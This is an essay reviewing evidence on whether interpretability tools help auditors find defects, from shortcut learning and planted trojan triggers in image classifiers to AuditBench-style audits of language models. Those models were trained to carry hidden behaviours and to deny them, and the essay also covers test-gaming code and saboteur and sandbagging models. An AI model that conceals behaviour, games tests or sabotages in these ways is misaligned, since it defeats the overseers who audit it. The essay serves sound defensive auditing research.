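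The program in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) compares many explanations and finds sounds that recur in the parts of recordings they mark as important, so a person doesn't have to notice each pattern themselves. It revealed, for example, that a model was using laughter to detect applause. A person still has to decide whether such a pattern is a defect, which is difficult without knowledge of the subject, as the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes. Laughter and applause often occur together, so an auditor could easily think the pattern reasonable.

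Studies often tell participants what to look for. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) explained shortcuts to participants with the example of wolves and snow, told them that the models used shortcuts, and asked them to mark concepts that seemed irrelevant. This tests whether people can recognise a spurious concept when they know that some are present, which is a useful skill but only part of an audit.

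*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) comes closer to testing whether comprehension scores predict how well people detect defects. Participants saw charts that explained biased models. Charts that stated the size and direction of each feature's effect improved comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations, increased perceived bias by 0.22, about a third as much, and reduced trust by 0.26. A developer who judged the charts by comprehension would have chosen the ones that made people more aware of the bias, but would probably have overestimated how much they helped.

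Adding information can also have the opposite effect. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested explanations of a model's decisions about candidates for the bar exam. One group of participants saw only basic information about the model and the candidate, a second also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. As its title states, the paper concludes that "trust junk" leads people to support a discriminatory model without good reason.

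## Which tools help people identify a planted trigger?

Some researchers test explanations on trojans instead of shortcuts. A trojan is a planted defect that makes a model give a particular wrong output whenever a trigger appears in the input. For example, a classifier might label any photograph with a smiley-face sticker on it "bullfrog". The researchers chose the trigger, so they know whether a participant has identified it. Ordinary test images usually don't contain the trigger, so the model passes its tests and its mistakes don't reveal the trojan.

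The knee engineer has X-rays with tags on them, so a heatmap can mark the tags. Someone auditing a classifier with a sticker trojan may have no image of the sticker, so she needs a tool that can produce one.

### Twelve triggers in one classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a 1,000-class ResNet50 classifier.

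| Type | Trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | A small picture pasted anywhere on the photograph | Clownfish → "albatross" | 92% to 98% |
| Style | The whole photograph redrawn in a certain texture | Elephant skin → "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| Natural feature | An object that is really in the photograph | Fork → "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

Half of the patch and style triggers worked on only one kind of object. A green star, for example, made the model mistake wallets, but no other objects, for orangutans. To plant each patch or style trigger, the researchers altered and relabelled about 1 in 3,000 training images. For each natural-feature trigger, they relabelled about 1 in 1,500 without altering the images. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an engineer would have seen no obvious sign of tampering.

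Unlike other trojans, those triggered by natural features might show up in test data. If forks are as common among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as among the relabelled training images, about 33 validation images show a fork, and the model would label about ten of those as cicadas. Someone who looked at every image the model wrongly labelled a cicada might notice the forks. No group in the study worked this way, so the study can't show how much the tools add to a careful look at the errors.

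### Nine tools and 1,000 people

Each of the nine tools produced 100 images for each trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the tool's own objective.

- Feature visualisation adjusts an image until a chosen neuron responds as strongly as possible. The researchers applied it to the output neuron for the affected class and to inner neurons that raise that output. For each, they tried two ways of encoding the image, called Fourier and CPPN, which made four tools.
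- TABOR, a method for detecting trojans, searches for a compact pattern that switches the model's answer to the affected class.
- Adversarial patches are pictures optimised to cause the wrong answer when pasted onto many different photographs.
- RFLA-Perturb makes such patches by altering the inner workings of an image generator, so they look more like real objects. RFLA-Gen retrains the generator instead.
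- SNAFUE looks through 265,457 pieces of natural images for ones that the model represents much as it represents the artificial patches, then keeps those that fool it best.

Casper and colleagues had developed the last three themselves.

The survey divided 1,000 people into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from a different tool, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table averages the published results by type of trigger.

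| Tool | Patches | Styles | Natural features | All 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| RFLA-Gen | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Output neuron, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patches | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Inner neurons, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Output neuron, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
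| Inner neurons, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

No single tool raised participants' average accuracy above 50%, and some of the correct answers must have been guesses. If a share k of participants recognise the trigger and the rest choose at random from the eight options, the share who answer correctly is k + (1 − k)/8. For RFLA-Perturb, with which 47% answered correctly, k is about 39%.

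That calculation is probably too simple, because people who didn't recognise the trigger often did worse than random guessing. Only 1% of participants chose the correct answer, a fork, when shown RFLA-Gen's images, compared with 98% when shown RFLA-Perturb's images for the same trojan. RFLA-Gen's images must have misled people by resembling one of the wrong options.

None of the tools worked in general for style triggers. The best single results were 45% for jellybeans with TABOR and 43% for elephant skin with RFLA-Gen, and most others were close to guessing or below it. The style trojans themselves worked almost every time, while the natural features worked less than half the time and were the easiest for people to identify with the best tools. So how reliably a trigger fools the model doesn't determine how easily people can find it. (The survey offered words as options for natural features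 and pictures for the other two types, which may also have made a difference.)

Someone who tested these tools only on patches would have chosen the CPPN image of the output neuron, which came fourth for natural features and last for styles. Across the nine tools, the rank correlation between success with patches and success with natural features is 0.68, while between patches and styles it is about −0.5. The negative correlation mostly reflects how often people were misled, but it is no reason to expect a tool that does well on one kind of defect to do well on another, even within the same model.

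Showing people the images from all nine tools gave the highest average, 49%, but this was not significantly better than RFLA-Perturb alone. For each of the 12 triggers, at least one tool did better alone than all nine together. If participants had seen only the best tool's images for each trigger, they would have averaged about 72%. Casper and colleagues recommend using a varied set of tools rather than searching for the single best one. This seems right, but an auditor with nine sets of images still has to decide which to trust.

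### Heatmaps of images with the trigger

In a separate automatic test, the researchers gave 16 feature attribution methods a large advantage by applying them to images that already contained a patch trigger. They calculated the correlation between each heatmap and the patch's true position for 100 images and two classifiers. Their baseline was an edge detector, which marks outlines in the image and ignores the classifier.

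Most methods struggled to beat the edge detector. Only Occlusion beat it consistently. Five others, including LIME, did modestly better on average.

The result depends on the score. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), measured the average difference between the heatmap and the trigger's true position at each pixel. By that measure, most methods usually beat the edge detector, but most almost never beat a blank map. A patch covers about 8% of the image, so a blank map is correct for the other 92%. The earlier version acknowledges that a heatmap can give a person the right idea without matching the trigger exactly. No people took part in this test, so neither score has been shown to predict whether someone would notice the trigger.

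### Can CLIP replace the participants?

The survey also allowed a direct test of whether an automatic score predicts how well people identify a defect. Casper and colleagues gave the same multiple-choice questions to CLIP, a 2021 model that measures how well images match other images or text. CLIP compared the tools' images with the eight options and divided its confidence among them.

CLIP's average confidence in the correct option ranged from 6% to 21% depending on the tool, while people using a single tool succeeded 12% to 47% of the time. Casper and colleagues conclude that people performed better and more consistently, and that human trials remain the best standard for now.

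CLIP's scores did not reflect some of the largest differences between tools. For the fork, people's success ranged from 1% to 98% depending on the tool, while CLIP's confidence in the correct answer never rose above 5%, so a developer would have had no good reason to prefer the tool that worked for nearly everyone. Low scores alone would not matter to a developer who only wanted to rank the tools. In Chen and colleagues' SimEvals, the algorithm was far more accurate than people but still identified the same best explanations.

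The task was harder for CLIP in one respect, because participants could look at all ten images together and look for what they had in common. For seven of the nine tools, CLIP judged each image separately, and the researchers averaged the results. Current models that can examine several images together might do much better, so the comparison is evidence against substituting CLIP for people but provides little evidence about newer models.

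### Recognising a trigger and searching for one

Participants in the survey didn't have to find a defect. The example question is, "Which of the 8 images below do they remind you of?" Someone could answer correctly without knowing that the images came from a classifier or that anything was wrong with the classifier.

Vague evidence becomes useful when people can choose from a list of options. One tool from a later competition produced written captions along with its images, and Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024) reproduces some of them. The caption for the apple trigger was "someone holding a blue and green object in their hands". A person choosing among an apple and seven unrelated things might well pick the apple, but hardly anyone would think of an apple from the caption alone. The caption for the sandwich trigger describes a hamburger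 with lettuce and tomato, which would be enough to identify it even without a list.

The researchers also gave each tool the wrong answer that the trigger produced, such as "cicada", and the tool searched for images that led to that answer. When a trigger worked on only one kind of object, most of the tools also received the right kind of starting photograph. An auditor who didn't know which class was affected would have to examine all 1,000 classes, or 10,000 images at ten per class. Only 16 classes had a trojan (the 12 in the survey and four that the researchers kept secret), and the tools would produce odd images for the other 984 as well. The survey had no questions about classes without a trojan, so it can't provide a false-alarm rate.

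Casper and colleagues mention another reason real defects may be harder to find. Planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong association between the trigger and the wrong answer, and associations models learn by accident may be weaker.

### The competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a contest with two challenges, which ran from September 2023 to March 2024. In the first, entrants had to beat the 49% from the original survey, using new images or captions for the same 12 trojans and the same kind of multiple-choice test. RFLA-Gen2, a modified version of RFLA-Gen, set a new record. The report concludes that several methods can now help people identify patches and natural features, but style triggers are still hard to identify. Either current tools can't reveal them, or members of the public can't interpret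 what the tools reveal. The four secret trojans gave a better test of open-ended search.

In the second challenge, entrants had to name the secret triggers, all natural features, without a list of options. They could use any method but had one guess per trigger, according to *Challenges and Prizes*, the competition page of MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), which ran the competition.

| Entry | Spoon → "lawn mower" | Carrot → "drum" | Chair → "coho salmon" | Potted plant → "punching bag" |
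| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right, so people can find a trigger without a list. But the entrants were specialists, and most used tools they had built. They had six months, and they knew that the model had exactly four more trojans and what type they were. They apparently also knew the affected classes, since the triggers were all that the organisers revealed afterwards. The knee engineer would have none of this information.

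SNAFUE did much worse here than in the survey. Its images had helped 77% of participants pick natural features from a list, but the entrant who used it named only one of the four secret triggers. This is weak evidence about SNAFUE, because it comes from a single entrant with four guesses and the triggers were different from those in the survey. It does fit the idea that images good enough for choosing from a list may be too vague for an open search.

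Two of the wrong guesses made with SNAFUE also make sense, because boxing gloves often appear with punching bags and a barrel looks like a drum. The tool may have correctly revealed what the model associates with those classes. If so, the entrant mistook a normal association for the planted one. Similarly, the original version of Prototype Generation, which synthesises images that strongly represent a class, tended to hide trojans behind more prominent features that the model had learned normally.

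Both entries that named all four triggers used a clean model to deal with this problem. TextCAVs measures how sensitive a class is to concepts given only as words. Its creator had a language model suggest thousands of concepts, then looked for those that affected the trojaned model more than an ordinary ImageNet model. RFLA-Gen2 compared the pairs of classes that the trojaned model mixed up with the pairs that a clean model mixed up. The knee engineer wouldn't need such a comparison if she had a clean version of her classifier, because the hospital could use that version instead.

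Researchers are still developing tools that reconstruct triggers. *DISTIL Data Free Inversion of Suspicious Trojan Inputs via Latent Diffusion* (2025) notes that earlier methods of this kind assume access to clean training data, and it presents a method meant to work without it. Reconstructed triggers are also used to scan and repair models automatically, which doesn't require a person to recognise them.

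### Comparing a suspect model with normal ones

If an auditor has normal models for comparison, she could check whether the suspect model's explanations look different from theirs. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) tested this with 12 normal ResNet50 classifiers, which differed only in the random starting point of their training, and 24 anomalous ones. The study used four heatmap methods and Caricatures, which are synthesised images of what a layer of the network responds to in a photograph.

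For each image, they calculated

anomaly score = average distance between the suspect model's explanation and the 12 normal ones / average distance between the normal ones.

The distance comes from a program that approximates how different two images look to people. A score well above 1 means the suspect model's explanation looks unusual. A model counted as detected if its average score over 50 ordinary photographs was higher than that of every normal model.

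| Method | Obvious anomalies (10 models) | Trojans (6) | Class number printed on training images (4) | Missing class or blurred faces (4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The obvious anomalies mostly came with lower accuracy on ordinary test images, so an engineer would usually have noticed them without any explanation. No method detected the models trained without one class of object or on photographs with blurred faces. Integrated Gradients was the best method for detecting the printed class number, which resembles the hospital tag, but the worst for detecting trojans.

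Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made the test easy. In practice, normal models also differ from one another in design and training, so an unusual one would stand out less. The researchers therefore treat failures as strong evidence against a method and successes as weak evidence for it. No people took part, and someone who could see that two heatmaps differed might still not know what was wrong with the model.

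They also repeated the test with two other versions of the distance measure and describe the results as robust. The contrast between obvious and subtle anomalies was robust, but the results for individual methods were less stable. Guided Backpropagation detected four of the six trojaned models with the original measure, one with the second and five with the third.

A second test used 40 normal images and 40 on which the anomalous model behaved unusually, such as photographs with the trojan's trigger. Denain and Steinhardt calculated how often a random unusual image had a higher anomaly score than a random normal one (50% by chance). For the six trojaned models, the rate was between 94% and 100% with all four heatmap methods. *What Do You See?* (2020), which tested seven explanation methods on 36 trojaned classifiers, had less encouraging results. Denain and Steinhardt note that those trojans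 were more sophisticated than their own. They also defined success differently, measuring only whether a heatmap looked unusual and not whether it marked the trigger.

Integrated Gradients detected only one of the six trojaned models from ordinary photographs, but when the images included the trigger, it distinguished trojaned models from normal ones at least 94% of the time. Its heatmaps may have been accurate in both cases, since a trojaned model behaves almost normally on a photograph without the trigger. Denain and Steinhardt point out that in practice an auditor has to anticipate the inputs on which a model will fail, which is much harder than recognising them when someone else supplies them.

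## Do scores for interpretability tools predict success in auditing language models?

Researchers test interpretability tools for language models much as they test those for image classifiers, by planting a defect and checking whether an auditor finds it. Most of the auditors in these experiments are AI agents, which are language models that can use tools over many steps without a person directing them. The results therefore apply to human auditors only by analogy. Using agents does let researchers repeat an audit of the same model many times, which they can't do with a person who has already learned the answer.

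### Audits of 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench by training copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model released in 2024, to each show one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

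The researchers planted each behaviour in four models. Two learned it from documents that described it, and two from example conversations in which an assistant behaved that way. The researchers also trained all 56 models not to admit the behaviour when asked, half of them more strongly than the other half.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each audit, it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another language model judged whether any were right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

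With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0%, and another, honesty steering, lowered it to 22.3%.

These rates don't measure how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a model without one, because every model had one and the agent was instructed to find it. An audit with one right guess and nine wrong ones also counted as a success, although a developer would have to investigate all ten. Some of the "wrong" guesses may have correctly described quirks that Llama already had, though.

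### Testing the tools without the agent

Audits were too expensive to repeat after every change to a tool, so Sheshadri and colleagues also developed two automatic scores that don't use the agent.

For the first, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads all of a tool's output at once and makes ten guesses, which the judge marks in the usual way. For the second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is told what the planted behaviour is, reads each piece of output separately and decides whether it is strong evidence of that behaviour. A tool passes on a model if at least 10% of the tool's output is rated strong evidence.

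The second score could easily make a tool look more useful than it is. Suppose a model cheats on programming tests and a tool's output mentions test cases. A judge who knows about the cheating would see this as a clue, but an auditor who doesn't know may see just one topic among many. The judge was told to reject clues too subtle for an auditor to notice, but it is hard to judge how subtle a clue is when you already know the answer.

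Most of the tools in the table need a short explanation:

- In text completion, the model continues a piece of ordinary text instead of answering a user.
- Petri is a program that holds long test conversations with a model. The agent could read summaries of the 50 most suspicious ones.
- Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations to push its answers in some direction. Honesty steering pushes towards honest answers, and prefill steering towards answers that begin like a confession.

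| Tool | What it produced without the agent | How the agent did with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text completion | Reliable evidence of some behaviours, if a second language model wrote the prompts | 58.0% with those prompts, about 35% without them |
| Petri | Summaries that in some cases described the behaviour directly | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | More evidence than four other versions of steering | 22.3% |
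| Prefill steering | More evidence than the same four versions | Better than chat alone on 8 of 14 behaviours, on the easiest models |
| Sparse autoencoders | Features on the right subject for some models | Little benefit |

The two kinds of steering are the clearest example of a mismatch between a tool's score and its effect on the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues chose both kinds, and set their strength, based on how much evidence they produced without the agent. One then helped the agent on some models, but the other made the agent perform worse overall.

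Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They illustrate it with examples but don't correlate the scores with the agent's success across all the tools, so the link between them could be weak or moderate. Any link is also harder to see because they tuned several tools on 12 of the models until the tools scored well, and dropped the steering versions that scored badly without testing them with the agent. The scores might therefore separate useless tools from promising ones even if they rank the promising ones poorly. In a summary of the work, the researchers cautiously conclude that testing tools in isolation "may be misleading" about how useful they are in practice.

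### Why good evidence did not lead to the right answer

Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons for the gap. The simplest is that the agent often didn't use its tools. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the audits that offered it. It also used some tools poorly. For instance, when it could choose the first words of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway.

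Some experimental evidence supports this reason. When a second language model wrote varied prompts for text completion and returned all the results together, the agent's success rate rose by about 23 percentage points. But the second model could supply up to 100 prompts and answers at a time, and these did not count towards the limit on the audit's length. Part of the gain may therefore have come from seeing more of the audited model's output, regardless of who wrote the prompts.

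Some tools also distracted the agent. Under honesty steering, models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri's effect also depended on the behaviour, so a developer who tested it on only one could misjudge it. The summaries raised detection of one behaviour, agreeing with users who are wrong, from 17 of 64 audits to 41, but lowered detection of another, a strong concern for animal welfare, from 60 to 37.

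In other cases the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model wrote programs that contained the answers to the tests instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the planted behaviour, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

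People also miss evidence in front of them, as they did in Chen and colleagues' data-bug task. But people, or a more capable agent, might be more willing than Claude Haiku 4.5 to keep using a tool that had already helped them. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help with their tools.

### Audits with people

Few experiments of this kind have used human auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues mention two earlier auditing games, exercises in which people look for a planted behaviour without knowing what it is. In one, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were graded. In the other, auditors couldn't identify the deliberately underperforming models from their inputs and outputs alone.

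A more recent audit, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), also included harmless models. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. With the usual correction for small numbers, this gives a d′ of about 2.1, although five models are far too few for a precise estimate. The saboteurs weren't trained to conceal their sabotage, so they were presumably easier to catch than the models in AuditBench. The result also doesn't show how much any one tool contributed.

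### The same tool on differently trained models

How well a tool worked in AuditBench depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. On models trained on documents, text completion with generated prompts succeeded in 86.6% of audits after the weaker training against admitting the behaviour and 82.6% after the stronger, perhaps because such models may well reproduce parts of the documents when they continue a text. The gains were modest on models trained on conversations, and largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against admitting the behaviour.

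Those last models were the hardest for the agent to audit. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone on these models, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A researcher who tested tools only on the easiest group would have recommended several that were useless or harmful on the hardest group.

Which tool helped also depended on the behaviour. In one group of models trained on documents, the agent found an opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits using chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. But neither tool helped it discover the habit of praising Anthropic researchers. A different tool, which made the model write messages as if it were the user, did help. Some of these imaginary users mentioned that they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to test how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the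 agent found the habit in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

### Predicting what an edit will do

The behaviours in AuditBench are artificial. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. They had one language model predict how edits to a prompt would change another model's behaviour, a task called counterfactual simulation, and measured how much each tool improved the predictions.

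Such a test needs many behaviours with known causes. Karvonen and colleagues found them with an automated procedure called CHIVE, which works in four steps.

1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. A second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour in the answers. It also writes a yes-or-no question that determines whether any single answer shows the behaviour.
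3. Claude Opus 4.6 then tries about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the model under study answers 30 more times, and a separate language model counts how many of the answers show the behaviour.
4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the proposed cause.

One of these behaviours was a mistake by Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google. A user asked it to explain a program containing this function:

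randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part is a whole number from 0 to 9, so adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma's output gave the range as 2 to 9. The range was wrong in 26 of 30 answers.

Claude Opus 4.6 then renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, and Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers. In further edits, "upper" and "lower" also produced the mistake, while neutral names such as "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Gemma had apparently relied on the names' meanings instead of working through the arithmetic, much as the knee classifier relies on a tag instead of the joint.

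Karvonen and colleagues turned up to four edits from each investigation into claims for the predictor to judge. Each claim is that the edit will change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out anything in between. Renaming the parameters changed the rate from 87% to 3% (83 points before rounding), so the claim about that edit is true.

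The gap between 15 and 50 points makes mislabeling by chance unlikely. With 30 answers before an edit and 30 after it, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of at most 13 points, so an edit with no real effect would hardly ever appear to change the rate by 50 points. The false claims were also plausible, because Claude Opus 4.6 had chosen them for testing. The researchers then removed claims with a vague cause, an effect they couldn't reproduce or more than one change to the prompt, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

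### Three tools without uplift

The main predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the prompt, Gemma's answer and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also use one of three tools up to five times. An activation oracle answered questions about a section of the text. A sparse autoencoder listed the features active at chosen words. A natural-language autoencoder, a more recent tool, described the activations at chosen words in ordinary sentences.

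The researchers chose these tools because they had helped in earlier auditing games. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. The researchers also repeated the test with predictors from two other companies.

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
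| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracles | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the text, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for a second, smaller model, Qwen3-8B. More tool calls or more words per call didn't help either. Karvonen and colleagues also had another language model, Claude Fable 5, try overnight to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, without success.

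The tools did change the predictor's answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude Opus 4.8 answered more often that an edit would make no difference. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. It did not get better at telling the two kinds of claim apart. If an edit that matters is the signal, d′ (sensitivity) was about 1.3 without the tool and 1.2 with it, while the criterion (bias toward answering "no difference") rose from about 0 to 0.3.

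In one example, Gemma was asked to recommend a small model for a chatbot and chose one that can't generate text. The predictor estimated the probability that adding an explicit requirement to reply in natural language would change this choice. The tool's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from models that can't, so the predictor lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25. This was right, since the edit made no difference.

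In the other example, a user asked about video streamers without naming one, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". xqc is a famous streamer, but the name also appeared in the prompt as the default setting for an unrelated function. The tool's descriptions were full of famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter and lowered its estimate from 0.56 to 0.32. In fact, changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

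The main problem seems to be that the tools rarely connect a cause with its effect. For the renamed parameters, a tool might show that Gemma represents "max" as an upper limit and is describing a range, but the predictor would still have to work out that one led to the other. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model search the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for direct statements of cause, and it found one for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the text.

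Unlike in an audit, each claim in this task already names a behaviour and a possible cause. Karvonen and colleagues argue, partly from a review of published debugging cases, that language models can usually guess the likely causes and that choosing between them is harder. That may be true once someone has noticed a behaviour, but the knee engineer hasn't noticed one yet.

The predictor also couldn't use tools that alter the model, such as steering, since these could come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. No one knows how well a perfect tool would do, because some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the task has no direct use, because anyone who can run the model can try the edit. They intend it as a stand-in for questions that nobody can check this way.

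### Does narrow training leave unusual traces?

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the way researchers plant behaviours is the reason tools help to find them but fail to explain natural ones. Researchers usually take a finished model and train it further on material about one subject. That subject then appears in the model's activations even when the prompt has nothing to do with it, so an auditor can notice that it is out of place. The prompt itself causes a natural behaviour such as the randomNum mistake, so nothing in the activations looks out of place.

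The contrast may be smaller than Karvonen and colleagues imply, since they cite AuditBench as one of the studies in which such tools clearly helped. AuditBench did find that activation oracles helped on the easier groups of models, but it found little benefit from sparse autoencoders on any group. The two experiments also set different tasks, so a difference in results isn't necessarily due to the training.

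There is good evidence that narrow training leaves traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 narrowly trained models with the same models before that training. They ran both versions on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words). They decoded these average differences into words and used them to steer the trained model.

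The texts were unrelated to the training, but the results often revealed what the training was about. For example, one model had learned false facts about baking. When the researchers steered it with the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about a method for baking cakes.

An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model's training had been about. Using the decoded words, the steered answers and five exchanges with the models, it identified the general subject for 91% of them. The best agent without the decoded words and steered answers had 50 exchanges and identified the subject for 39%. The agent with this information also gave a largely complete description of the training for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without it.

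Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Because all the training material shares a subject, a model can reduce its errors by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations that lay along the average difference with the original model's values. This made the trained models worse at predicting their training material, and two of the three better at predicting ordinary text.

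The broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left few or no traces, which supports Karvonen and colleagues' explanation. The effect of mixing unrelated text into the training material also supports it. Adding one unrelated text for every ten on the subject made the traces much weaker, and with equal amounts of each, the agents no longer reliably identified the subject. However, the models also learned the false facts less well, especially one of the three tested, so some of the traces may have weakened simply because the behaviour did.

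In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this uncertainty. They planted three harmless behaviours in small models with about a billion parameters: believing false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the resulting models showed the behaviour about equally often. AuditBench had no such adjustment, so some of its models may have been easier to audit just because they showed their planted behaviour more often.

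The tools' success still varied widely with the training method. No method was always the easiest or hardest to audit, but the one that built the behaviour into a stage of the model's ordinary training, instead of adding it afterwards, was usually among the hardest. This method is closer to how a behaviour might arise naturally, so the result fits the explanation.

Their results on unrelated text fit less well. Szablewski and colleagues mixed equal amounts of related and unrelated training material. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing made the behaviour clearly harder to identify in two, easier in two and made little difference in four. With the logit lens, mixing did tend to make behaviours harder to read, and part of this work used different tools from those of Minder and colleagues. But more varied training material evidently isn't enough on its own to make a behaviour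 hard to find.

The largest effect came from distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. Szablewski and colleagues collected answers to prompts from each model with a planted behaviour, then trained a clean model of a different design on those answers. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% of the time in the models trained on their answers, although both groups showed the behaviour about equally often.

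This complicates the explanation, because the second group had narrow training too. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that documents and conversations written to plant a behaviour have an unnatural style, and that the tools may partly be detecting this style. A model that learns from another model's ordinary answers picks up the behaviour without the style. If so, the tools' success depends on whether the training material is unusual for the model, and narrowness is only one way it can be unusual.

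None of this tests the explanation directly. To do that, someone would have to give Karvonen and colleagues' prediction task to models with planted behaviours and see whether the tools then helped. There is clearer evidence that a tool's success with a planted behaviour in one model is a poor guide to its success with the same behaviour in another, because two models can behave in the same way and differ greatly in how much a tool reveals about them.

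Many of the best results also depended on comparing the model with a version from before the behaviour appeared. Szablewski and colleagues point out that auditors of real models often have no suitable version for this comparison.

### Models' explanations of themselves

An auditor can also ask a language model to explain its own answers. These explanations may help someone predict what the model will do, even if they are not true. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.

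Each model answered questions based on real records, for example whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted how it would answer for another record that differed in one or two details, such as the patient's age. They made each prediction once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues measured the benefit as

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

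If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, for instance, it removes a third of the errors, so the normalised gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations raised accuracy, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points.

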